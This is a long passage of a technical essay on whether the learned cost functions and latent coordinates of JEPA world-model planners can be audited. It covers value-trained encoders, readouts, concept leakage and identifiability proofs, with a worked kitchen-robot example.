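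### Training the distance to match a value

LeCun is a co-author of a paper that breaks such a rule on purpose. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that the distance between two latent states tells the planner how hard it is to get from one to the other. They define the value of a state s for a goal g as minus this distance:

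V(s, g) = −‖Enc(s) − Enc(g)‖

Every step that the agent spends away from the goal costs 1. The training therefore pushes the encoder towards

V(s[t], g) ≈ −1 + γ·V(s[t+1], g)

where γ, set to 0.98, makes distant steps count for less. The training examples are random trajectories, most of which wander. To keep the wandering from inflating the distances, the loss weights an error four times as heavily when the next state turned out better than the current estimate implied. This pulls the estimate towards the better routes in the data.

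If the training worked perfectly, the distance from the goal to a state n steps away would be (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/0.02. That gives 9.1 for ten steps and 43.4 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 50. In some runs the encoder trained on this loss alone, and the predictor learned to forecast the encoder's vectors afterwards. The planner then minimised the distance to the goal, as an ordinary JEPA planner would.

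The researchers tested these planners in a room divided by a wall with a door, where the agent took small or large steps, and in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data. Some planners used a quasi-distance, which can change when the start and end points are swapped. The table gives the share of plans that succeeded, out of 200 for each wall setting and 80 for the maze. The first row gives results for a standard JEPA with a term that keeps its vectors spread out.

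| Encoder's training | Distance | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | plain | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value | plain | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value | quasi | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value and prediction | plain | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Value and prediction | quasi | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

With a plain distance, value training helped in both wall settings but did slightly worse in the maze, by about four plans out of 80. With the quasi-distance, it beat the standard JEPA in every setting. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training lowered five of the six scores and left the other unchanged. These are small tasks, and Destrade and colleagues expect prediction-based training to cope better with random environments. Still, engineers who choose encoders by how well they do on such tasks would have a reason to train them on the value objective.

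The reply holds for encoders like LeWorldModel's, but not for JEPA planners in general. Suppose two robots each have to choose between two doors on opposite sides of a room. From the left door, the goal is 10 steps away, and one of those steps passes close to a person. From the right door, it is 14 steps away with nobody near. Engineers train the first robot's encoder with a cost of 1 per step. Ignoring the discount, the latent distances from the two doors are 10 and 14, so the robot goes left. For the second robot, they add a cost of 5 for any step close to a person. Its distances are 15 and 14, so it goes right. Both robots have the same written cost, the distance between two vectors, so someone reading the formula would miss the second robot's penalty for getting close to a person, which is in its training code and then in its encoder's weights.

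Value training also gives the distance a meaning that a person can state. In Destrade's system, the distance should equal the discounted number of steps to the goal, and a person can check this in a simulator. The objective that moves into the encoder is also narrow, because the user still supplies the goal as a separate observation. Someone who reads the training loss along with the formula can understand more about this planner's cost than about LeWorldModel's. The meaning is only approximate, though, because the researchers conclude from their imperfect results that the learned values are inaccurate. They think the errors are probably worse between states that are far apart.

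*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) also shapes the encoder for planning, but without using values or goal labels. It adds a penalty when the path through latent space bends, measured by the angle between consecutive movements. Straight-line distance underestimates the length of a curved path (by about 36% for a semicircle), so straighter paths make it a better guide to the number of steps remaining. With a simple gradient-based planner, success improved by 20 to 30% when the agent replanned as it went, and by 20 to 60% when it did not. Although the encoder learns nothing about the robot's objective, the researchers have still fitted it to the formula that will score its outputs.

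Bai and Xiong go further and train a separate, directed cost along with the encoder, using the number of steps between states in recorded demonstrations as labels. On the OGB-Cube manipulation task, they planned with the ordinary latent distance instead of the directed cost, and success still rose by 14.2 percentage points over LeWorldModel. Hu and colleagues train the encoder to make latent distances correlate with distances between hand-picked simulator variables. Averaged over several search budgets, success rose by 0.3 to 11.7 points on all five of their tasks with both search methods. They kept LeWorldModel's planning formula, so their choice of variables appears only in the training.

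Destrade and colleagues also tried keeping the objective out of the predictive encoder. They trained one encoder on prediction to make the forecasts and a second on the value loss to compute the cost. In the wall setting with small steps, this planner succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the single value-trained encoder and 55% for the standard JEPA. The researchers do not consider this an improvement. An auditor might still accept six fewer successful plans out of 200, because the objective would have shaped only the second encoder, which engineers could test or replace without changing the forecasts.

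## The case that the inputs can be made readable too

Engineers can test an encoder only if they can find out what its vectors represent. People who hold a middle position agree with Algon that a short formula over unexplained vectors reveals little, but they expect that engineers can build checks on the inputs. A readable cost function would then be as useful as those checks.

One such check is a network that translates latent states into text, which Roman Leventov suggested in a comment on Byrnes's post. He believed the idea came from LeCun's paper but could not find it there. The network could greatly reduce how much people have to interpret. In LeWorldModel, they would have to interpret 192 numbers for each state instead of 15 million parameters.

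A translation would not reveal whether a forecast is right. In the hot pan example, even a perfect translation of the forecast for plan B would describe a cool pan.

Byrnes mentions a larger benefit in a footnote. In an agent built to LeCun's plan, he says, the intrinsic cost might not match what the designers intended, and the critic's estimates might not match the intrinsic cost. If people could read the trained critic well enough, they could compare it directly with the designers' intentions, and the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect. Suppose the intrinsic cost registers heat only when the gripper touches something hot. The critic may learn to assign a high cost to any lit hob. An engineer who could read this in the critic would know that the robot tends to avoid lit hobs, although no intrinsic term mentions them. Byrnes doesn't claim that anyone can read a critic this well yet.

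### What a readout can find

The most common tool is the readout. Engineers fit it with the encoder frozen, then test it on held-out states. The simplest readout is linear, a weighted sum of the latent coordinates.

Maes and colleagues fitted readouts to LeWorldModel on Push-T, where an agent pushes a block towards a target. The table gives the correlation between the readouts' estimates and the true values.

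| Quantity | Linear readout | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Block's location | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 |

For the block's angle, the linear readout accounts for about 81% of the variation and the network for 98%. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) repeats the test with a modified training method. It matches or beats LeWorldModel on most measurements, but its linear readout of the block's angle is slightly worse. An auditor who cares about one quantity therefore has to test it in the specific model being audited.

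A flexible readout recovers more information, but it may compute some of that information itself. A large enough network could calculate the block's angle from any vector that still identified the image. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on linear readouts to study two large video encoders.

A poor readout result is also hard to interpret, because the sensors may never have carried the information. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a simulator where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained a separate network to estimate each property from the sensor record, and it reached an R² of 0.78 for stiffness. They then fitted linear readouts to several world models. The stiffness readout scored −0.01, no better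 than guessing the average, on a model that received touch readings but had to predict only future latent states. It scored 0.50 on a model with the same inputs that also had to predict its sensor readings, including touch.

The effect was stronger in recordings from a real robot. Before any training, a linear readout could recover the current force from the encoder's output with an R² of 0.91, since the force reading was one of the inputs. After training on latent prediction alone, the R² was −0.16. With pose and force added to the prediction targets, it was 0.88. Engineers who give an encoder a sensor reading therefore can't assume that a linear readout will still recover it from the latent state after training.

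### A variable that the cost ignores

A successful readout shows that a person can extract a quantity from the latent state, but not that the predictor uses it in its forecasts or that the cost responds to it. In TwoRoom, for instance, LeWorldModel's cost misled the planner even though a readout could recover the agent's position.

Tan and colleagues measured whether forecasts use a quantity by comparing two slopes:

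S = (change in the forecast per unit of the quantity) / (change in the real outcome per unit of the quantity)

S is the change in the forecast divided by the true change when a physical quantity varies. If one more unit of drag shortens a glide by 10 cm but the predicted glide shortens by only 2 cm, S is 0.2. A forecast that follows the physics gives 1, and one that ignores the quantity gives 0. To try to make mass more readable, the experiment added training targets that depend on it, then compared the result with a baseline and with a model that received the true parameters.

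| Mass | Baseline | Extra targets | True parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout (R²) | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| S for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the predicted effect | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The extra targets made mass almost five times as readable, but they did not reduce the error in the predicted effect of a push. On free glides, a linear readout recovered drag almost perfectly from one model, yet that model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther. Another model had a weaker readout on the same glides, but its forecasts followed the physics closely, with S at 1.04. These were small models in a two-dimensional world, and larger ones may behave better, but the results are enough to show that an auditor has to test separately whether a property can be read from a model and how the model uses it.

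The written cost helps with the second test. An engineer can render two scenes that differ only in the heat of the pan, encode both, and calculate the cost of each. If the costs are the same, the cost does not depend on heat in that scene, even if a readout can recover the heat accurately. To test forecasts, the engineer can run the predictor from both scenes and compare the costs of the states it produces.

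### Pictures and sentences

Readouts work only for quantities that someone thought to label. An image could also reveal things nobody had listed, such as water on the kitchen floor. A JEPA has no built-in way to produce images, but engineers can train a decoder afterwards, with the encoder frozen, to turn latent states into images.

Maes and colleagues used a decoder to recover the visual scene from a single LeWorldModel state of 192 numbers. They also decoded forecasts that the model made from three real images and a sequence of actions, in a task where a robot arm handles a cube. The decoded forecasts preserved the overall scene but did not fully preserve finer details such as the angle of the gripper. Possible causes include the forecast losing the angle and the decoder failing to draw it.

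A sharp picture is also ambiguous, because a decoder or language model attached to an encoder has its own learned parameters and can supply details that the encoder's vector never contained. Liu (2026) calls this the attribution problem in *Probing the Latent World*. If nearly every hob in the training images was cold, the decoder may draw a cold hob whenever the vector doesn't encode whether the hob is hot. A language model that translates the vector into text can likewise write a fluent description of a kitchen from what it learned about kitchens in training.

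A translator for forecasts might also learn to describe what usually happens instead of what was forecast. Captions belong to real images, so engineers might train the translator by pairing each forecast with a caption of what later happened. If pans left on that hob usually stayed hot, the translator could learn to write "hot pan" for a state from which the cost function computed a heat of 0.1. That would be true of the kitchen but would misdescribe the cost function's input.

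Liu proposes putting a small set of symbols between the encoder and the language model, so that the language model receives symbols instead of the vector. Liu built only the symbol stage, for V-JEPA 2, with a codebook of eight symbols learned without labels. The mix of symbols differed significantly between pairs of human actions chosen to contrast in grip, object shape or timing. But each symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action, and telling apart two equally common actions takes one bit. Liu attributes the weak signal to a common core that the encoder uses for all actions, but eight symbols may also be too few. Liu did not establish what any of the symbols means, so nobody can yet turn them into a sentence.

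### Changing one thing at a time

Interventions can test a reading in a way that passive observation can't. An engineer changes one factor, either inside the network or in the world it observes, and watches what happens.

Joseph and colleagues used videos of a rolling ball to find out how many separate axes in a video encoder's internal state carry the ball's direction of motion. They fitted a linear readout, removed the axis it used, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this until the readouts were no better than chance. This took about 40 to 50 readouts in the early-middle layers and up to 80 near the output. They then tried to change the encoded direction of motion by shifting the internal state. Shifting it along one readout's axis left the decoded direction more than 80° from the target, when a random guess would average 90°. Shifting it along all of the axes brought the error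 below 0.5°.

An auditor who tests whether a cost uses a variable can miss the dependence by shifting the latent state along only one axis. Suppose the auditor has an accurate readout for a person's direction of travel, shifts the state along that readout's axis, and finds that the cost stays the same. The cost may still depend on direction through dozens of other axes. The auditor can avoid this problem by rendering a second scene in which the person walks the other way, because the encoder then changes every coordinate that responds to direction. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also intervenes on internal representations, changing those of the video encoder VideoMAE while it runs.

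How much can be read also depends on the layer. In V-JEPA 2, readouts that separated physically possible videos from impossible ones were close to chance in the early layers, rose to about 85–95% accuracy a third of the way through the encoder, and declined towards the output. A planner computes its distance from the encoder's output, so information that an auditor finds in a middle layer may be weaker, or harder to extract, in the vector passed to the cost function.

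In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) intervene in a simulator by saving its full state and running it forward twice, once with the action under study and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so the difference between the two latent states is the effect of the action. In one synthetic system, the state has a slot for each of four objects and three nuisance variables. The nuisance variables rose and fell with the action in the training data but had no causal link to it.

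One model had to pick the slot that each action entered, and it picked a nuisance slot in every test case. After extra training on which slot responded first in the paired runs, it picked the right object 99.95% of the time. Prediction error would have been the wrong basis for choosing which model to trust, because the model with the lowest error had no component for locating the action.

The same method could test the kitchen robot. Engineers would run a simulated kitchen twice from one saved state, switch on the hob in only one of the runs, and compare the latent states and costs. They would need a simulator that can restore that state exactly, and a real kitchen can't be reset this way.

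### Readouts in unfamiliar combinations

A readout can also pass every test and fail when familiar things occur together for the first time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain how this can happen when a network packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has coordinates. Suppose a latent state has only two coordinates and has to hold three concepts, of which at most two are active at once:

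s = hot × (1, 0) + person × (0, 1) + wet × (−1, −1)

In the training data, a person may appear with a hot pan or a wet pan, but no pan is both hot and wet. A readout that takes the first coordinate and treats negative values as zero therefore always gives the correct heat on this data. The first coordinate equals the heat when a person appears with a hot pan, and it is negative when a person appears with a wet pan, whose heat is zero.

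Now the planner imagines holding a hot pan under the tap. With hot and wet both at 0.9, the state is

s = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (−1, −1) = (0, −0.9)

The readout gives a heat of 0 for a pan that is almost at full heat. The information is still in the vector, because no other combination of two concepts produces that vector. Recovering it takes sparse coding, a method that looks for the smallest set of concepts that explains each vector.

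Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, sparse coding needs about 920 coordinates and a linear readout about 20,000. They also tested both methods on held-out combinations of concepts in synthetic data. With up to 500 concepts, linear readouts classified the new combinations correctly 83% of the time and sparse coding 92%. Sparse coding reached about 97% when they supplied the true direction of every concept.

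Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a list of concept directions and a quick way to estimate which of them are active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that these had no consistent advantage over linear readouts, mainly because the learned directions were wrong. Sparse coding had the same problem when it had to learn directions for thousands of concepts. The tests on real networks covered only language models and familiar combinations of concepts, so they don't show how often world models fail in this way. But a planner that searches through thousands of action sequences is likely to produce combinations that nobody recorded.

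### Concept bottleneck models

Engineers can guarantee that a cost uses a readout by writing the readout into it:

cost = 3 × hot(s) + 3 × near-person(s) + 0.1 × energy(s)

Here hot(s) is a trained function that estimates the pan's heat from the latent state s. Singh's repair of LeWorldModel was similar, with position in place of heat. An auditor has to find out whether hot(s) responds only to heat. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, the closest tested parallel to such a cost function.

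A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. A network first scores the image on named concepts, such as black wings or medium size for a photograph of a bird. A second function, which can be very simple, then predicts the species from the scores. A user who spots a wrong score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

In 2021, researchers began to report that the scores contain more information than their names suggest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two of these studies. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image affected each score, and found that an accurate score may also depend on features that don't belong to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when scores can take any value between 0 and 1, the second stage can use them to get information about other concepts or about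 the answer itself, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that leakage can occur even with concepts unrelated to the task.

An accurate score can still leak information about something else. For example, a pan's "hot" score might be 0.80 when the kitchen is empty and 0.81 when a child is present. As a measure of heat, the score is off by at most 0.01, but a trained second stage could learn to treat 0.81 as a sign of a child. If an engineer then checked a thermometer and corrected the score to 0.80, the correction would remove the only sign that a child was there.

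*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". This kind of leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse.

A handwritten cost has some protection against extra information in its input scores. In the kitchen formula, the extra 0.01 adds only 0.03 to the cost, and no second stage learns to exploit it. The formula resembles an independent bottleneck, in which the second stage never trains on the predicted scores. LeCun's critic lacks this protection because it learns from whatever the latent states contain. And if engineers trained hot(s) together with the rest of the robot to complete tasks, training could push other useful information into the score. The handwritten formula also can't correct for a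 detector that relies on the wrong features. If people in the training images usually sat on chairs, near-person(s) might rise near an empty chair, and the formula would still multiply that score by 3.

Later work has produced ways to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores, one for leakage about the task and one for leakage about other concepts. The first is, on average over the concepts,

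(information the predicted score carries about the answer) − (information the true concept carries about the answer)

The second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. The researchers could produce models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, so accuracy cannot replace these scores.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for ProbCBM. It was only 0.002 for a third design, ECBM, because ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A planner with leak-free readouts would be just as hard to audit if it didn't use those readouts to choose its actions.

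Other researchers have tried to prevent or reduce leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks eliminating it would often be a mistake, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. For instance, a model without a concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets the information some other way. He proposes allowing leakage as long as predictions still improve when a user supplies correct concept values, and training models directly for that improvement. He also points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

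His argument is stronger for classifiers than for guardrails. If near-person(s) also responds to dogs, the robot may be more careful around dogs than its formula suggests. But the auditor doesn't know this and can't rely on it, and retraining the detector could remove that response without changing the written cost. Adding a term for dogs would be safer.

*Phys-JEPA* (2026) divides a world model's latent state into a part that training ties to measured physical variables and a residual that can hold anything else useful for prediction. A cost could use only the physical part, so the residual would affect the score only through the forecasts. The physical part would still need tests for leakage, which accurate supervision of a concept does not rule out.

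### Four conditions for trusting the reading

With these instruments, a person can reasonably take "3 × hot(s)" to be a penalty on heat if four conditions hold.

1. The coordinates mean what the formula says. A score called "hot" that really follows steam will fail for a dry pan. Engineers can test this case by case, and identifiability proofs try to show when training must recover the right variables.

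2. The needed variable is present. If the camera can't distinguish a lit hob from a cold one and no other input does, no readout can recover the difference. A failure classifier, which is a readout trained to recognise unsafe states, has the same limit.

3. The reading holds on the futures that the planner searches for. Tests on recorded scenes may not cover a hot pan under a running tap, and a search for low costs favours any state in which the readout gives too little heat.

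4. The reading survives further learning. An update to the encoder can change what a coordinate stands for while the formula stays the same. Leventov would slow the world model's learning so that the checks, and the people who use them, can keep up.

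## Whether the learned coordinates correspond to quantities people can name

Identifiability results aim to prove that training can end only in coordinates with known meanings, which would leave engineers with less to test. They show that any encoder with the best possible training score must recover the world's true variables, up to a stated ambiguity. Every such proof needs assumptions about the world. The ambiguity matters as much as the assumptions to a person reading a cost function, because it determines which formulas keep their meaning.

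In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove what they describe as the first identifiability result for JEPAs. In their setting, training recovers the true variables up to a rotation. A rotation preserves the distance to a goal, but it can mix several variables into each learned coordinate, so a limit on one named variable can't simply be applied to one coordinate.

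### What the training must recover

LeJEPA is the training method that LeWorldModel extends to planning. The theory describes the world by N true variables, z. A camera turns them into an image by some unknown process, and the encoder turns the image into N learned coordinates. The function h covers both stages, so h(z) is the vector that the encoder produces when the true variables are z. Training uses pairs of views, such as two nearby video frames, with true variables z and z′. It minimises

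average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², on condition that h(z) follows N(0, I)

The first part draws the two vectors together. SIGReg approximately enforces the condition that the coordinates are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about the world. The variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes. Both views have the same overall distribution. Each variable's new value is some function of its old value, plus noise that does not depend on the old value. Their main theorem adds that every variable is Gaussian and changes according to

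z′ᵢ = ρ·zᵢ + √(1 − ρ²)·noise

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views and has the same value for every variable. Under these assumptions the loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and an encoder reaches that minimum only if

h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof splits each learned coordinate into parts that are linear, quadratic, cubic and so on in the true variables. The higher-order parts are less correlated between views. If ρ is 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.9² = 0.81 and the cubic part 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Minimising the loss means maximising this correlation, so a linear coordinate has a lower loss than one with half of its variance in the quadratic part, which reaches only 0.855. The Gaussian condition then rules out linear maps that stretch the variables or copy one of them into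 several coordinates, which leaves rotations. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, although they entered several standard results as axioms.

More training cannot remove the rotation, because every rotation of the latent vectors has the same loss. Rotating an isotropic Gaussian distribution leaves its shape unchanged and preserves the distance between any two vectors.

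### A limit on temperature

Suppose the kitchen has only two variables. One is the pan's temperature, z₁, and the other is its distance from the nearest person, z₂. Both are in standardised units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Training reaches its optimum with these coordinates:

h₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

h₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The pan's safety limit is a temperature of 2. An engineer who assumes h₁ is the temperature writes the rule "h₁ above 2 is too hot".

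| Pan | z₁ (temperature) | z₂ (distance) | h₁ | Verdict of the rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, far from anyone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 | too hot | within the limit |
| Very hot, close to someone | 2.5 | −1 | 1.06 | within the limit | too hot |

The rule misses the pan that could burn somebody and raises a false alarm for the other. Counting alarms would not reveal the fault, because h₁ and z₁ have the same distribution, so the rule flags 2.3% of states, as a correct rule would. But it catches only about a third of the pans that are too hot, and about two thirds of its alarms are false.

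The mismatch gets worse with more coordinates. If a rotation spread temperature evenly over 192 coordinates, each would have a correlation of only 0.07 with temperature. A limit on any one of them would catch about 3% of the overheated pans, hardly more than the 2.3% it would catch by chance.

The learned coordinates preserve distances. The squared distance between the two pans, for example, is 1² + 2.5² = 7.25 in the true variables and 1.125 + 6.125 = 7.25 in the learned coordinates.

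To repair the rule, the engineer has to recover temperature from both coordinates:

z₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Training doesn't supply these weights, so the engineer has to fit them as a linear readout on states with known temperatures. The theorem guarantees that a weighted sum is enough. In the ideal case without noise, 192 suitably varied measurements would determine the weights for 192 coordinates, and the readout would then be right for every state. The earlier failure with a hot, wet pan could not happen, because the theorem assumes one coordinate for each variable. However, the weights would apply only to that trained encoder, since another training run could end in a different rotation.

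### What a distance to the goal measures

Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner finds the same plan at the same cost in the learned coordinates as in the true ones, provided that the encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation and the cost stays the same when every state rotates. The squared distance to a goal image meets the condition on the cost because the goal passes through the same encoder and rotates along with the state.

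The exact formula matters here. V-JEPA 2's planner adds up absolute differences instead of squaring them, and that sum can change under a rotation. Suppose one state differs from the goal by (1, 1) in the true variables and another by (1.8, 0). Their absolute differences add up to 2 and 1.8, so the second state is closer. In the rotated coordinates of the pan example, the sums are 1.41 and 2.55, and the first state is closer. (V-JEPA 2 does not train with SIGReg, so the theorem would not cover it in any case.)

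Weights on individual coordinates also change their meaning. Suppose the engineer wants to keep temperature and distance near their averages, with temperature mattering four times as much, and writes 4h₁² + h₂². In the true variables, this is

2.5z₁² + 3z₁z₂ + 2.5z₂²

Temperature and distance now have equal weights, and the cost has a third term that the engineer never intended. In an appendix discussing such costs, Klindt and colleagues write that weights set in the learned coordinates "silently" correspond to different weights on the true variables. They don't treat this as a problem for planning, because the planner still finds the best plan for the actual cost. But an auditor who read the formula would have approved a different cost.

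Distance avoids this problem by treating all directions alike, but this also means it can't single out the variables that matter. After perfect recovery, the squared latent distance is the sum of the squared differences in all the encoded variables, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the goal photo shows a pan on the table and the robot's arm folded. Plan P leaves the pan 0.5 standard deviations from its goal position and the arm 2 standard deviations from its own, for a cost of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. Plan Q leaves the pan 1.9 standard deviations away but folds the arm, for a cost of 3.61. The planner chooses Q, although the person who took the photo cared only about the pan.

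Some irrelevant variables are harmless. If no plan can affect the daylight in the kitchen, daylight adds the same amount to every plan's cost and doesn't change the ranking. But anything the robot can move, cover or switch on may change the ranking.

A distance can also count the same variable several times. The theorem assumes as many coordinates as true variables, and Klindt and colleagues tested cases where the numbers differ. With eight true variables and up to 16 coordinates, the spare coordinates stayed nearly empty. With two true variables and a different way of scrambling them, the encoder filled the spare coordinates with nonlinear functions of the same two variables. A linear function of the true variables then explained only 61–73% of the variation in the coordinates, down from 98.5% with two coordinates. Spare coordinates might be one reason LeWorldModel's distances flatten out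 in TwoRoom, where two numbers give the agent's position and the latent state has 192 coordinates.

### Worlds that meet the assumptions

Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds that satisfy their three basic assumptions, linear recovery is guaranteed only when the variables are Gaussian. LeJEPA's objective favours the features that change most slowly. For any single variable, the slowest feature always rises or always falls with the variable, but it is linear only if the variable is Gaussian. The proof assumes only that the learned coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In experiments, SIGReg's stricter condition was more robust to heavy-tailed variables than this weaker one.

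Many variables that a guardrail needs do not look Gaussian. A hob is either on or off, so its temperature falls into two clusters. Battery charge has a minimum and a maximum. A pan's temperature also depends on the hob's, which breaks the independence assumption. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian. They call such points "arguments rather than evidence" and leave variables that depend on each other as an open question.

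The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose that temperature has a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive views, and a person's distance has a correlation of 0.95. The quadratic part of temperature then has a correlation of 0.99² = 0.98, which is higher than the distance's. An encoder with two coordinates scores better by using them for temperature and squared temperature and leaving out the person's distance. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in a test. It can happen when the fastest variable changes more than about twice as fast as the slowest. A pan cools over minutes and a person can cross a kitchen in seconds, so their speeds differ by more than that.

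Differences in speed can help other methods, such as xSFA, an older algorithm that Klindt and colleagues compare with LeJEPA. xSFA extracts the slowest variable, removes everything that depends on it, and repeats. If all the speeds differ, it can recover each variable separately. But errors build up from one round to the next, and Klindt and colleagues put its practical limit at about six variables.

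Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder in a Gaussian world:

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is the gap between the training loss and its optimum, and ε measures how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated with equal variance. With ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.105 and the bound is 0.13. If the error reached this bound and fell entirely on temperature, the recovered value would typically be off by 0.36 standard deviations. An engineer could allow for that by lowering the limit, for example from 2 to 1.5. But the bound only limits the average error over all states, and the error could be much larger in the rare states where a pan is close to the limit.

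### From synthetic worlds to a robot arm

Results on synthetic data built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions closely matched its prediction. Klindt and colleagues generated between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian variables, scrambled them with a nonlinear network, and trained an encoder on the result. A linear readout recovered the variables with an R² above 0.999 for every number of variables up to 2,048. At 4,096, R² dropped to 0.66 with the usual batch of 256 examples per training step but returned to 0.999 with a batch of 1,024. The encoder had the same structure as the scrambling network run backwards, so these tests show that training finds the solution when the encoder can represent it, but not that an ordinary encoder can recover the variables underlying camera images of a real scene such as a kitchen.

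Other synthetic tests confirmed that both parts of the objective matter. When the Gaussian condition received half the weight in the training loss, the encoder produced Gaussian vectors that contained almost no information about the true variables. An auditor therefore can't judge an encoder by whether its outputs look Gaussian. The alignment loss, which measures how far apart the paired vectors are, was a better guide. Among encoders that had already recovered most of the variables, those with a lower alignment loss tended to recover them better. This could reduce the labelling an auditor has to do, but only where the assumptions hold.

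A harder test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose position depends on two joint angles, one at the shoulder and one at the wrist. The encoder received only small images of the arm. In one condition, the researchers sampled the angles from a Gaussian, and R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. In the other, they used recordings of the arm as a trained policy moved it towards targets. The table shows the results for these recordings by the number of frames between the two views.

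| Frame gap | Coordinates predicted from the angles (R²) | Shoulder predicted from the coordinates (R²) | Wrist predicted from the coordinates (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The first R² column shows how well a linear function of the true angles predicts the learned coordinates. It would be 1 if the coordinates were a rotation of the angles. A negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. The other two columns instead show how well a linear readout of the coordinates predicts each angle.

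The two directions matter for different costs. A distance uses the coordinates directly, so it becomes less accurate if they bend or contain something other than the angles. The first column never exceeds 0.50, so a linear fit leaves at least half of the variation in the coordinates unexplained. A limit on one joint uses only the readout. At a gap of eight frames, the readouts reached about 0.8, so their typical error was a little under half a standard deviation. On this arm, the joint limit would have been easier to recover than the distance, although in theory a rotation breaks the limit and leaves the distance unchanged.

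At the shortest gaps between frames, even a readout could not recover the wrist angle. Consecutive frames were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 or more for both joints, so pulling their vectors together taught the encoder very little. The policy also favoured two wrist positions, which made the wrist angle far from Gaussian, and the wrist changed faster than the shoulder. Because the recordings broke several assumptions at once, the experiment cannot separate the effects of these violations. The researchers also tested every encoder on the same Gaussian-sampled images, which included some arm positions unfamiliar to the encoders trained on the recordings. This may have lowered those encoders' scores.

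Klindt and colleagues conclude that training data should come from something close to random exploration. They used the same arm in both conditions and changed only how it moved. A household robot would normally record purposeful behaviour, and few people would let it move hot pans at random to improve its coordinates, although engineers could do this in a simulator.

The researchers then compared straight lines between start and goal in the latent space with the paths those lines represent in the arm's true angles. With the best Gaussian-trained encoder, the paths over 30 pairs of positions were statistically indistinguishable from ideal ones, but they were longer with the encoder trained on recordings. This supports the planning theorem's claim about distance, although the test did not use a learned predictor.

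The theorem does not include a predictor, although LeWorldModel has one. In small synthetic tests, adding a predictor barely changed the recovery (an R² of 0.987 to 0.989 in each case). Klindt and colleagues warn that a flexible predictor could in principle make up for a distorted encoder, so good forecasts would not prove that the coordinates were right. They also say there is still no proof that training recovers the effects of actions.

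Photographs have no list of true variables to compare with the learned coordinates, so the researchers tested whether linear readouts could detect properties that people had labelled, such as pose, colour and background. On the nine properties with enough examples, readouts from a LeJEPA encoder averaged 67.7% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for the best of four other trained encoders, 54.5% for an untrained network and 50% for guessing. Noisy labels limit any readout's accuracy, but a guardrail would need much more than 67.7%.

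### One variable for each coordinate

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove a result that would suit named limits better. Under their conditions, the learned coordinates are

(r₁(s_π(1)), r₂(s_π(2)), …, r_d(s_π(d)))

where s₁ to s_d are the true variables, π changes their order, and each r is an invertible function of a single variable. Temperature might end up as coordinate 7 on a stretched scale, but coordinate 7 would contain nothing else.

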